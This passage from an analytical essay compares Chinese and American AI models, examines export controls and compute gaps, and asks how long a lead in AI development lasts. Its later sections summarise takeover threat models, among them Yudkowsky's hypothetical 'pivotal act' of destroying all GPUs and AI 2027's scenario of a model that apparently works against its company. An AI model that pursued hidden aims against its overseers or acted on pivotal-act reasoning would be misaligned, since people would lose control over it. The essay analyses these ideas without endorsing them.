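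The analysis by scaling01, written within days of the release, shows how much the estimated lag depends on the measure. It uses two indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. For each index, scaling01 calculated the lag both from the release dates of the American models just above and just below Kimi K3's level and from trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

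| Index | Lag from neighbouring models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI (estimated score) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is and includes FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The longer estimate is the better guide to how far Moonshot was from the frontier overall, though the shorter one is more useful for choosing a model to build websites.

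Moonshot's own table had the same bias. It listed 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the tests were about images or agent work. None of the 35 was about hacking or biology, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them.

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the hacking ability that Moonshot had left out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The other was a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, and the best American models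 reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best American models. It also did better on both exercises than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. The agencies ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. The agencies didn't estimate a lag from these results. CAISI does not seem to have done a general evaluation of Kimi K3 like the one it did of V4.

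All of these comparisons leave out models that the public can't use. Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Scaling01 estimated that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, five points above Kimi K3. Extending the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 expected one to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai were steeper and put the date in late December 2026, about nine months after the announcement. Each projection is extrapolated from a handful of models.

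### Catching up by era

SemiAnalysis, whose estimate of DeepSeek's chips was influential in 2025, reached a different conclusion about the trend in August 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argue against viewing the gap as one continuous line. Each era began when a leading company found something new and jumped ahead. Competitors then worked out what it had done and closed the gap, until the next jump.

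The study compared the main open and closed models of each era on the benchmarks people cared about at the time and combined the results into one score. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware in use at each open model's release to test it. They found that the time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved with each era.

Two halvings across three eras are weak evidence of a trend. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that choosing a single best model for each moment is subjective. More importantly, they measure how long followers take to match the *first* closed model of an era. By then, the leader is usually selling a better model. R1 matched the earliest reasoning model in about four months, but OpenAI had already announced o3. If new ideas also came more often, followers could copy each one faster and faster while their lag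 behind the current frontier stayed the same.

On this reading, the study is compatible with Epoch AI's figures. R1 came early in the reasoning era, so its lag was short. Over the next year the leaders improved their reasoning models and then their agents, and the lag grew. By the time of Kimi K3, followers may have worked out most of the agent era's new methods. Cloutier and colleagues do see one difference between R1 and the newest open models. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

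METR, CAISI, Epoch AI and scaling01 used different tests on different models over a year and a half, but their results also agree on where Chinese models are close. The gaps were smallest in competition mathematics, science questions and everyday programming, and large in hacking, research-level mathematics and held-out or very long tasks. Nearly all estimates of the gap in general ability from the end of 2025 to the summer of 2026 are between four and eight months. Lower estimates come from indexes weighted towards programming and agent work, or from tests that the developer chose.

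### The delays of November 2026

Late in 2026, reports began to point to slower releases by Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and that the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

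A day later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), in Tom's Hardware, gave a possible lag of up to nine months in its headline. That would be at most one month longer than the lag CAISI had measured in the spring, which was eight months. In early December, 钛媒体 assumed in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that American models were ahead again in the latest rankings, and asked why.

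Chinese developers had voiced such worries before, when the published score gaps looked small. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported.

None of this measures the lag. A late model can still be a good one, and companies that want looser rules or more money have reasons to describe their difficulties to reporters. But longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are always five months behind the advancing American frontier on the day they come out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 and averages 11. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, so the average national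 lag would grow by less than three months.

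## Whether the episode shows export controls failing or working

If export controls work, Chinese developers should release new models more slowly, so the delays of November 2026 look like evidence in the controls' favour. In January 2025, many people had seen V3 and R1 as evidence against them. Some concluded that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the frontier anyway. Others thought they had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Defenders replied that the controls take years to have their full effect, and that they limit how many chips a country has, which may not show in any single model.

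### What the controls could achieve

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Controls might prevent Chinese developers from making a model of a given ability, or only delay it. They might also limit how widely anyone can run the model, and so how much work it can do for a country's companies and armed forces.

These aims differ greatly in how many chips the controls must keep out. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and needs 20,000 of them for three months to train its best model. To prevent that training run, the controls would have to take away more than 98% of the chips. If they took away half, the run could go ahead as planned, but the country would have 480,000 chips for everything else during those months instead of 980,000. Its developers could then run about half as many experiments or serve about half as many users. Fewer experiments would probably delay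 the next model, though it's hard to say by how much.

The US government never clearly chose between these aims. Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, which is a goal of delay, while the Commerce Department's concerns about weapons and surveillance had more to do with prevention and use.

### A near-frontier model appeared anyway

Jeffrey Ding judged the controls by whether they stopped other countries from developing frontier models, and called them "ineffective". By that standard he was right, or very nearly. Sanderson and colleagues concluded more cautiously that controls can't completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models.

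The export controls that V3 tested had a large gap, since the H800 was legal to sell to China for about seven months in 2023. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, stresses that America had freely sold most of the chips behind V3 and R1. The episode therefore shows that the US government set its thresholds badly in October 2022 and took a year to correct them, but it can't show what DeepSeek would have done if selling the H800 to China had been illegal from the start.

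If the controls had made no difference, we would expect Chinese developers to have stayed close to the frontier and had all the chips they wanted. They have stayed within four to eight months of the frontier on most estimates, but they have complained about access to chips throughout. In July 2024, Liang said the problem was chip bans, not money. David Feith writes in a Hudson Institute publication that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also named access to chips as a major constraint.

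At a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang put the gap between Chinese and American models down mainly to computing resources, according to a leaked transcript described in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). An investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine, and DeepSeek did not reply to the reporters. Executives have reasons to exaggerate a shortage in public, so these private remarks are a little harder to dismiss, though a company raising money also has a reason to say that it needs more hardware.

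The controls have failed more clearly at keeping banned chips out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the estimated total, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

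Amodei argued in January 2025 that $1 billion in trade can be hidden but that even $10 billion would be hard to hide. At $30,000 per H100, Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling comes to about $20 billion. The actual cost may have been lower, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but Amodei was probably too optimistic about enforcement. Smuggling on this scale also suggests that the chips matter, since Chinese buyers would be unlikely to take the trouble and risk if they could do as well without them.

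### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings published the best-known version of the argument that export controls backfired two days after Nvidia's share price fell. It argued that companies with unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't succeed by adding more chips. If scarcity led DeepSeek to find ways to save computing power, developers without restrictions should have found fewer of them.

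V3's main saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers developed for language models years before the export controls, when they had plenty of chips. Sanderson and colleagues cite one Google model from that period, the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model using the same amount of computation per token. DeepSeek developed the design further and made it work on a modest cluster, but it didn't need the controls to discover it.

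Amodei also says that efficiency gains are routine at every leading company, with many small ones of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times, and occasionally one of 10 times. His example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all tests at about a tenth of the price. Prices include profit margins, so this is only a rough guide to costs. Still, a tenfold fall in 15 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies had stopped caring about efficiency.

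Liang estimated in July 2024, 21 months into the controls, that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as their rivals for the same result. This also suggests that scarcity had not yet made them more efficient. He did not treat scarcity as a help, either. CSIS quotes him as saying in 2023 that High-Flyer had always aimed to deploy as much computing power as possible.

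Two years later, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that Chinese developers were largely keeping pace with the closed American companies in efficiency. He based this on V4's new attention design, which handles texts of a million tokens with little compute. His judgment is an educated guess, because he can't see the American companies' methods.

Meta is the best evidence for the backfire argument. It had as many chips as it could pay for, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B with a design that needed about ten times as many operations per token as V3's. That looks like what Brookings described. But Meta's choice of a simple, compute-heavy design doesn't show that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the same choice.

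Even if scarcity did produce some of DeepSeek's techniques, the controls would have backfired only if those techniques helped China more than America. DeepSeek published them, so American labs can use them too. In a hypothetical example from Amodei, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Suppose a new technique makes training ten times as efficient. A follower with $10 million goes from 40% to 60%. If the pattern continues, a leader with $100 million that adopts the technique goes from 60% to 80%, so the follower is still 20 points behind.

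Some techniques help the richer developer more. Sanderson and colleagues separate advances that save about the same proportion of computing at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs, and they put mixture of experts in the second group. They also trained very small models at two sizes, where the techniques that work at any scale together cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The techniques that depend on scale made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones.

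These models were far too small to show the benefit of mixture of experts at full scale, so its classification rests on other people's results. The classification also doesn't imply that a follower can't use the design. Sanderson and colleagues think it helps most in training runs of more than 10²³ operations, and V3's used over thirty times that. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit, but a company with more chips could benefit at least as much.

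Brookings also warned that China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. Nobody can settle this yet. The shortage has pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how they have adapted, for example by processing many users' requests in large batches. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but not catch up with Nvidia's, because export controls also restrict what Huawei needs to make more and better chips. Some of Huawei's progress also came from abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, it had bought more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) through shell companies.

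### Limits on quantity

Amodei argued that V3 and R1 hardly tested the controls. In his account, their purpose was to stop China from getting the millions of chips he thought would be needed in 2026 or 2027 to build AI smarter than nearly all humans. They were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. According to the reports he relied on, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as a major American AI company, and he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. He had already called for stricter controls before R1 came out.

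Lennart Heim made a similar case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He argued that controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run, and that they had substantially slowed China's progress despite poor enforcement. McGuire went further in April 2026, taking V4's failure to compete with the best American models as proof that the controls were working.

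The controls also take time to have their full effect, because they stop new purchases without taking away old chips. In 2023 an H800 was as fast at arithmetic as anything Nvidia sold. By 2026 Nvidia's B200 and B300 were each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while Huawei's Ascend 910C was equivalent to about 0.76. A company limited to old Nvidia chips or new Huawei ones falls further behind in computing power every year, even if it keeps all its chips.

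The argument that export controls are working could be used to explain away any result. If a good Chinese model is taken to show only that single training runs are hard to stop, and a disappointing one to show that they work, no model could count as evidence against the controls. The argument is worth little unless it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. It leads to at least three: America's lead in computing power should grow, Chinese companies should have trouble serving their users, and the lag between Chinese and American models should eventually lengthen.

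### The gap in computing power

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

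The 90% range for Horinger is the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, only an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of how two countries compare, since China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts America's total capacity at about seven times China's. For new chips, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of an even larger gap in 2026, with American companies producing the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s and Huawei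 62,000 to 160,000.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity of the two countries | 7 times | Freedom Frequency |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| New chips from Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times | Somala and Bye |
| New chips from all American companies and Huawei | 43 to 111 times | Feith |

The gap in new chips is much larger than the gap in total capacity, largely because China already has many American chips, both legal and smuggled. If China had to rely on Huawei and its smaller domestic competitors from now on, the total gap would probably move from 7 towards 25 as the old chips wore out. Freer chip sales would also have made the total gap much smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than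 it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, those chips would have more than doubled the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

Defenders of the controls were right about this part. Yet Horinger alone has about 40 times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3. On paper, a country with several such sites has more than enough computing power to train a model of that size. The controls therefore look like a very poor means of prevention, although DeepSeek's reported trouble with training on Huawei chips suggests that theoretical speed alone isn't enough.

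### A large gap in chips and a short lag

Amodei and McGuire have more difficulty explaining why the lag is so short. A digest of Liang's remarks to investors, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), gives DeepSeek the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series Nvidia chips and describes it as chasing the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power. Suppose the amount of training that DeepSeek's chips can do, after allowing for better methods, grows by a factor of $r$ each year. The time it needs to make up a factor of 20 is

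$$12 \times \frac{\ln 20}{\ln r} \text{ months}$$

If methods improve at Amodei's rate of 4 times a year and DeepSeek gets no more chips, this is about 26 months. If DeepSeek also doubles its chips every year, $r$ is 8 and it is about 17 months. According to the same digest, Liang puts China 12 to 18 months behind, a range that includes the second figure. But even the longest estimate for V4, from CAISI, put it only eight months behind.

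Copying from American models could explain part of the difference, and so could the way companies use their chips. The leaders serve far more customers and run more projects, so their advantage in training any one model may be much less than twentyfold. Some advances also need few chips. Liang told the investors that research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the kind behind R1, depends more on ideas than on hardware.

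In January 2025 Amodei expected several companies to "rapidly" lose the ability to make good reasoning models as spending on them rose. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all making good ones. Heim made the opposite mistake when he forecast in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. By December no Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index. He was right, however, that America would keep far more computing power. McGuire thinks that closing every loophole would produce a lead of years. By the calculation for 20 times fewer chips, that is possible, but only if the controls also stop Chinese companies from learning from American models, which McGuire counts as a loophole.

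### Fifteen months from R1 to V4

DeepSeek released V2 about six months after its first large model, and V3 between seven and eight months after V2. V4 came 16 months after V3 and 15 after R1. The first two intervals were about the same length, and only the third was unusually long. A company that ran short of chips might show a similar slowdown, though DeepSeek had not been doubling its pace beforehand.

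SemiAnalysis blames the delay on Huawei's chips, which fits the report that DeepSeek failed to train on them after Chinese officials encouraged it to try. Beijing might not have pushed Huawei's chips so hard without the American export controls, but DeepSeek apparently had Nvidia chips to return to. So at least some of the lost time came from Chinese industrial policy and not directly from a lack of chips.

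Other companies' records also make the 15 months weaker evidence. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without facing controls, while Moonshot, working under them, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Version numbers partly reflect marketing, and both OpenAI and DeepSeek improved their models considerably between the big releases.

### Enough chips to train but not to serve

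After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge in demand (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). But he thought the main reason was probably that the company had not foreseen the model's popularity. New models often strain their developers' capacity, he said, so an American company with a sudden success might have had to pause subscriptions too.

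DeepSeek's inability to offer V4 Pro to most customers is better evidence, because DeepSeek must have seen it coming. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, so another chip would pay for itself in that time as long as there were customers for it. If DeepSeek could have bought more chips, it would presumably have done so before turning customers away.

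But a shortage of chips inside China doesn't stop data centres elsewhere from running Chinese open-weight models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives its competitors a way to spread their models. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, considers adoption the more important contest. He notes that Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, and that a cheap, second-best model may be good enough for most countries.

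The controls therefore seem to limit what Chinese companies can sell from their own servers, and perhaps how much China can use AI, much more than they limit the worldwide use of Chinese models. They may also cost those companies revenue that would have paid for research.

### China without controls

The length of China's lag doesn't by itself show whether export controls worked, because nobody has observed how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. Suppose the lag is seven months. If it would have been two months without the controls, they added five. If it would have been seven anyway, they had no effect, and if it would have been nine, they backfired. Each side in the debate estimates the lag without controls from its own assumptions.

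The gap in computing power can't be attributed to export controls alone either, because money limits Chinese companies too. Chan attributes their shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Alibaba might well spend more if it could buy the best chips, but these figures suggest that America would have had a large lead even without the controls. In 2024, when a hedge fund was funding DeepSeek, Liang said that money was no obstacle, but by May 2026 he was talking to outside investors.

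The controls' effect is still harder to isolate because Beijing blocked the H200 chips that Washington was willing to license. For much of 2026, China's supply of those chips therefore depended at least as much on Chinese policy as on American policy.

Among followers not restricted by export controls, Meta is the closest comparison to DeepSeek. Its experience with Llama shows that a company can have plenty of chips and still fall behind the leaders. But the two companies differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how DeepSeek would have done with Meta's chips.

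The most useful data for narrowing the question would be each developer's total computing power over time, broken down by chip type and use. If the October 2023 rule had a real effect, Chinese companies' training runs should have grown more slowly than American ones once the H800s bought earlier were fully in use. Intervals between model releases would also help if the comparison covered many companies and included only models clearly better than their predecessors.

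The existing figures are poorly suited to comparing the lag before and after each rule, which would be the obvious check. Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier figures to compare against. The lag was longest in May 2024, seven months after the H800 ban, and had fallen to about four months when R1 came out. The peak probably reflects how long GPT-4 went unmatched, and the fall probably reflects how new reasoning models were. Neither is likely to have much to do with the ban, so the figures are not good evidence that it worked almost at once and then stopped working.

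November 2026 may provide a sharper test. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American AI companies acted that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. If the controls do little, the lag should stay at about four to eight months through 2027. If the quantity of chips matters as much as Amodei and McGuire think, the lag should grow well beyond that, and Chinese companies should release fewer large models. If scarcity produces innovation, the lag might grow at first and then shrink as new methods arrive. But because the three measures came together, a longer lag would show only that they work in combination. Ahmed already attributes the current trouble jointly to export controls, immature Chinese chips and the campaign against distillation, and the lag alone won't show how much each contributed.

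## What the episode says about how long a lead lasts

The lag between developers matters for AI safety as well as trade policy. A familiar argument in the field is that the first developer of very powerful AI will have only months before others match it, so it must act quickly or lose the chance. DeepSeek's results look like evidence for this argument, because the company came close to o1 within months using a modest cluster.

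### The argument and its sources

The best-known version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he wrote more than two years before V3. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. Elsewhere in the essay the leader has only six months, and the follower is Facebook AI Research, part of Meta. He reasons that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so developers with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power can build the same thing. Roughly, the argument is:

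1. Some developer will be the first to build AI that would kill everyone if its aims were wrong.
2. Others will be able to build such AI six months to three years later, even if the first developer holds back.
3. At least one of them will build it without getting its aims right.
4. Only a drastic intervention, a "pivotal act", can prevent this, and it requires AI that is itself powerful enough to be dangerous.
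5. The first developer must therefore make its AI safe enough to carry out the pivotal act, and must do so before the others catch up.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is destroying all the GPUs in the world. He does not advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a fictional scenario intended as a forecast. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. A note cites R1 for comparison and adds that it probably trailed o1 by more than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI must have had a comparable model some months before o1's release.

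Later in AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team suspects that a new model is working against the company and wants to stop using it. Executives resist because DeepCent is only two months behind. The company thus treats a short lead as a reason to keep going, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as a reason to prepare one decisive act. AI 2027 presents this as a forecast, not as advice.

### What V3 and R1 can support

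V3 and R1 bear mainly on the claim that others will soon catch up. They are not evidence about whether AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, or whether only a pivotal act could prevent that. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's parameters despite the model's weak safeguards is slight evidence that some follower will be careless, though a model that helps criminals when asked is a different problem from one that pursues its own aims.

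The episode fits Yudkowsky's forecast of how fast a follower can catch up. R1 was one and a half to seven months behind, depending on the measure, and most later estimates of the lag for Chinese models are between four and eight months. A five-year lead would have been evidence against his forecast. But his range is wide enough to include even the 14 months a Chinese model took to pass GPT-4, so R1 added only modest support to what was already known in 2024.

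The follower he named, Meta, has done less well than DeepSeek despite having plenty of chips. This doesn't weaken his argument, which depends on only one follower succeeding, but it suggests that money and chips are poor predictors of which company will succeed.

### Models the public can't use

Published lags are usually measured between release dates, but Yudkowsky's time limit starts when the leader first has the dangerous ability. In 2026 the public release could come months later. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to scaling01, and selected organisations got it on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about as well on Epoch AI's index, in June. Anthropic's employees may therefore have had AI of that level three and a half months before the public, although the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic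 announced in April.

In a less precise example, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that by the time people saw the launch video for Gemini 4 Argon, the company would be several models ahead internally (凤凰网, *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发*, 2026).

The eight-month lag that NIST published for DeepSeek V4 covers only publicly released models. To estimate the lag between the companies' internal models, one has to correct for delays on both sides:

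$$\text{internal lag} = \text{lag between releases} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

Adding the leader's release delay of three and a half months to the eight months between releases, then subtracting an assumed one-month delay for the follower, would give an internal lag of ten and a half months. The follower's delay counts because followers, too, can have a working model before they release it. DeepSeek, for example, had a working version of R1 before it released V3, so at least 25 days before it released R1.

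These delays can also make a follower seem to be catching up when it isn't. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about models with strong hacking and weapons-related abilities. If so, Kimi K3 seemed closer to the leaders partly because they had delayed their releases. scaling01 also thought that more thorough safety testing in America could add another month to the true gap.

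However, a leader can't use the whole internal lag, because it first has to find out what its new model can do and then agree on a response. If that takes four months, the leader has six and a half months left of a lead of ten and a half.

### Secret methods

R1 is weak evidence of how fast a secret method would spread. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and OpenAI was already selling the result. The cycles Cloutier and colleagues describe also begin with a model the leader has released. If the leader uses a new method only internally, competitors have no product to study and may not know the method exists.

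It is hard to say how much longer the lead would then last. Cloutier and colleagues think that no method stays secret forever, and companies working on the same problems often find similar solutions. Z.ai apparently came close to Mythos at hacking without querying it. This is only one case, involving one skill, and it came after Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do. Still, it suggests that secrecy is weak protection when the leader's advance comes from doing more of what everyone already does.

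### Followers that did not catch up

DeepSeek is a biased example because it became famous by succeeding. A fair study would take every company that was trying to match o1 in late 2024 and record how long each one took, or that it never did. The list would include Meta and Google. Google released a reasoning model a month before R1, but according to scaling01, it had fallen behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index by July 2026. Europe has money and talent, but scaling01 saw no serious attempt there to compete.

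DeepSeek didn't repeat its success when o3 came out. After eight months, no Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index. The later projections have the same bias, as scaling01 acknowledges, because they follow the fastest-growing Chinese companies, whose risky bets succeeded.

How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Anyone estimating how long DeepSeek will need next time should include its slower attempts. For Yudkowsky's argument, the fastest follower is the right one to look at, since one is enough. Suppose each of $n$ followers has a probability $p$ of matching the leader within six months, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

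$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, the chance that at least one follower succeeds is 65% with ten followers and 27% with three. A lead can therefore be short even though each competitor will probably fail. In reality the followers' chances aren't independent, because a shortage of chips or a well-kept secret affects many of them at once. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. The example also suggests that having fewer serious competitors would lengthen the lead even if the remaining ones were no slower.

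### The same lag at a faster pace

The size of an eight-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The capability gap between leader and follower is the pace of progress multiplied by the lag, so if the lag stays at eight months and the pace doubles, the gap doubles.

NIST's figures for V4 show what that would mean in practice. V4 was about eight months and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which gave GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving a task. At twice the pace, the same eight months would be worth 920 points, and the ratio of the odds would be

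$$3^{920/200} \approx 156$$

On a task the follower solves half the time, the leader would fail about once in 157 attempts instead of once in 13 or 14.

The length of the tasks a model can handle shows the same effect. scaling01 estimates that models' time horizons in software work double about every four months. At that rate, a leader eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long as the follower can. If the horizon doubled every two months, the leader's tasks would be 16 times as long.

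Whether a faster pace of progress helps the leader depends on what the leader wants to do. For a pivotal act or a military advantage, the gap in capability matters most, and a faster pace makes an eight-month lead a larger gap. Safety tests that need three months of human work still take three months, and a leader that pauses for eight months gives up 920 points of advantage instead of 460. But if AI can do much of the safety research, the leader may get more of it done in the same eight months.

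### Whether AI that does AI research lengthens a lead

The lag might not stay constant if AI began to speed up AI research. It would depend on who gets the faster pace, and when. Suppose the follower starts eight months behind and AI makes research 1.7 times as fast. The table shows the gap a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace. The figures are based on everyone then continuing at their current speed.

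| Who speeds up | Distance | Observed lag | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Both at once | 8 | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| The follower eight months after the leader | 13.6 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Only the leader | 16.4 | 9.6 months | 16.4 months |

If the leader and the follower speed up at the same time, the lead gets shorter, because the follower needs less time to make the same progress. If only the leader speeds up, the follower will need more than 16 months to reach the leader's current level, although the observed lag is still under ten months. Past releases would then badly understate the leader's advantage.

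Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether such a speed-up has begun. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. That month, Brin said Google's models had started to help build their successors. On 29 November the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

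These accounts may be compatible, since AI could do a large share of the research while the overall pace stays the same if the remaining problems are harder or experiments have to wait for chips. The October report is the better evidence on pace because it refers to a measurement, while Brin and Kavukcuoglu were speaking generally about their company's products.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the update calculates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about $2^{0.8}$), or 1.2 at the low end of METR's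 range and 2.4 at the high end.

The estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Such a large revision after one report is a reason for caution. The project's earlier forecasts also ran ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

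Even if the 1.7 figure is right, it doesn't show which row of the table applies, because followers have AI research tools too. Kimi K3 ranks alongside Fable 5, according to scaling01, at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run quickly on GPUs. Followers can also use the leaders' released models, though an unreleased model speeds up only the company that has it.

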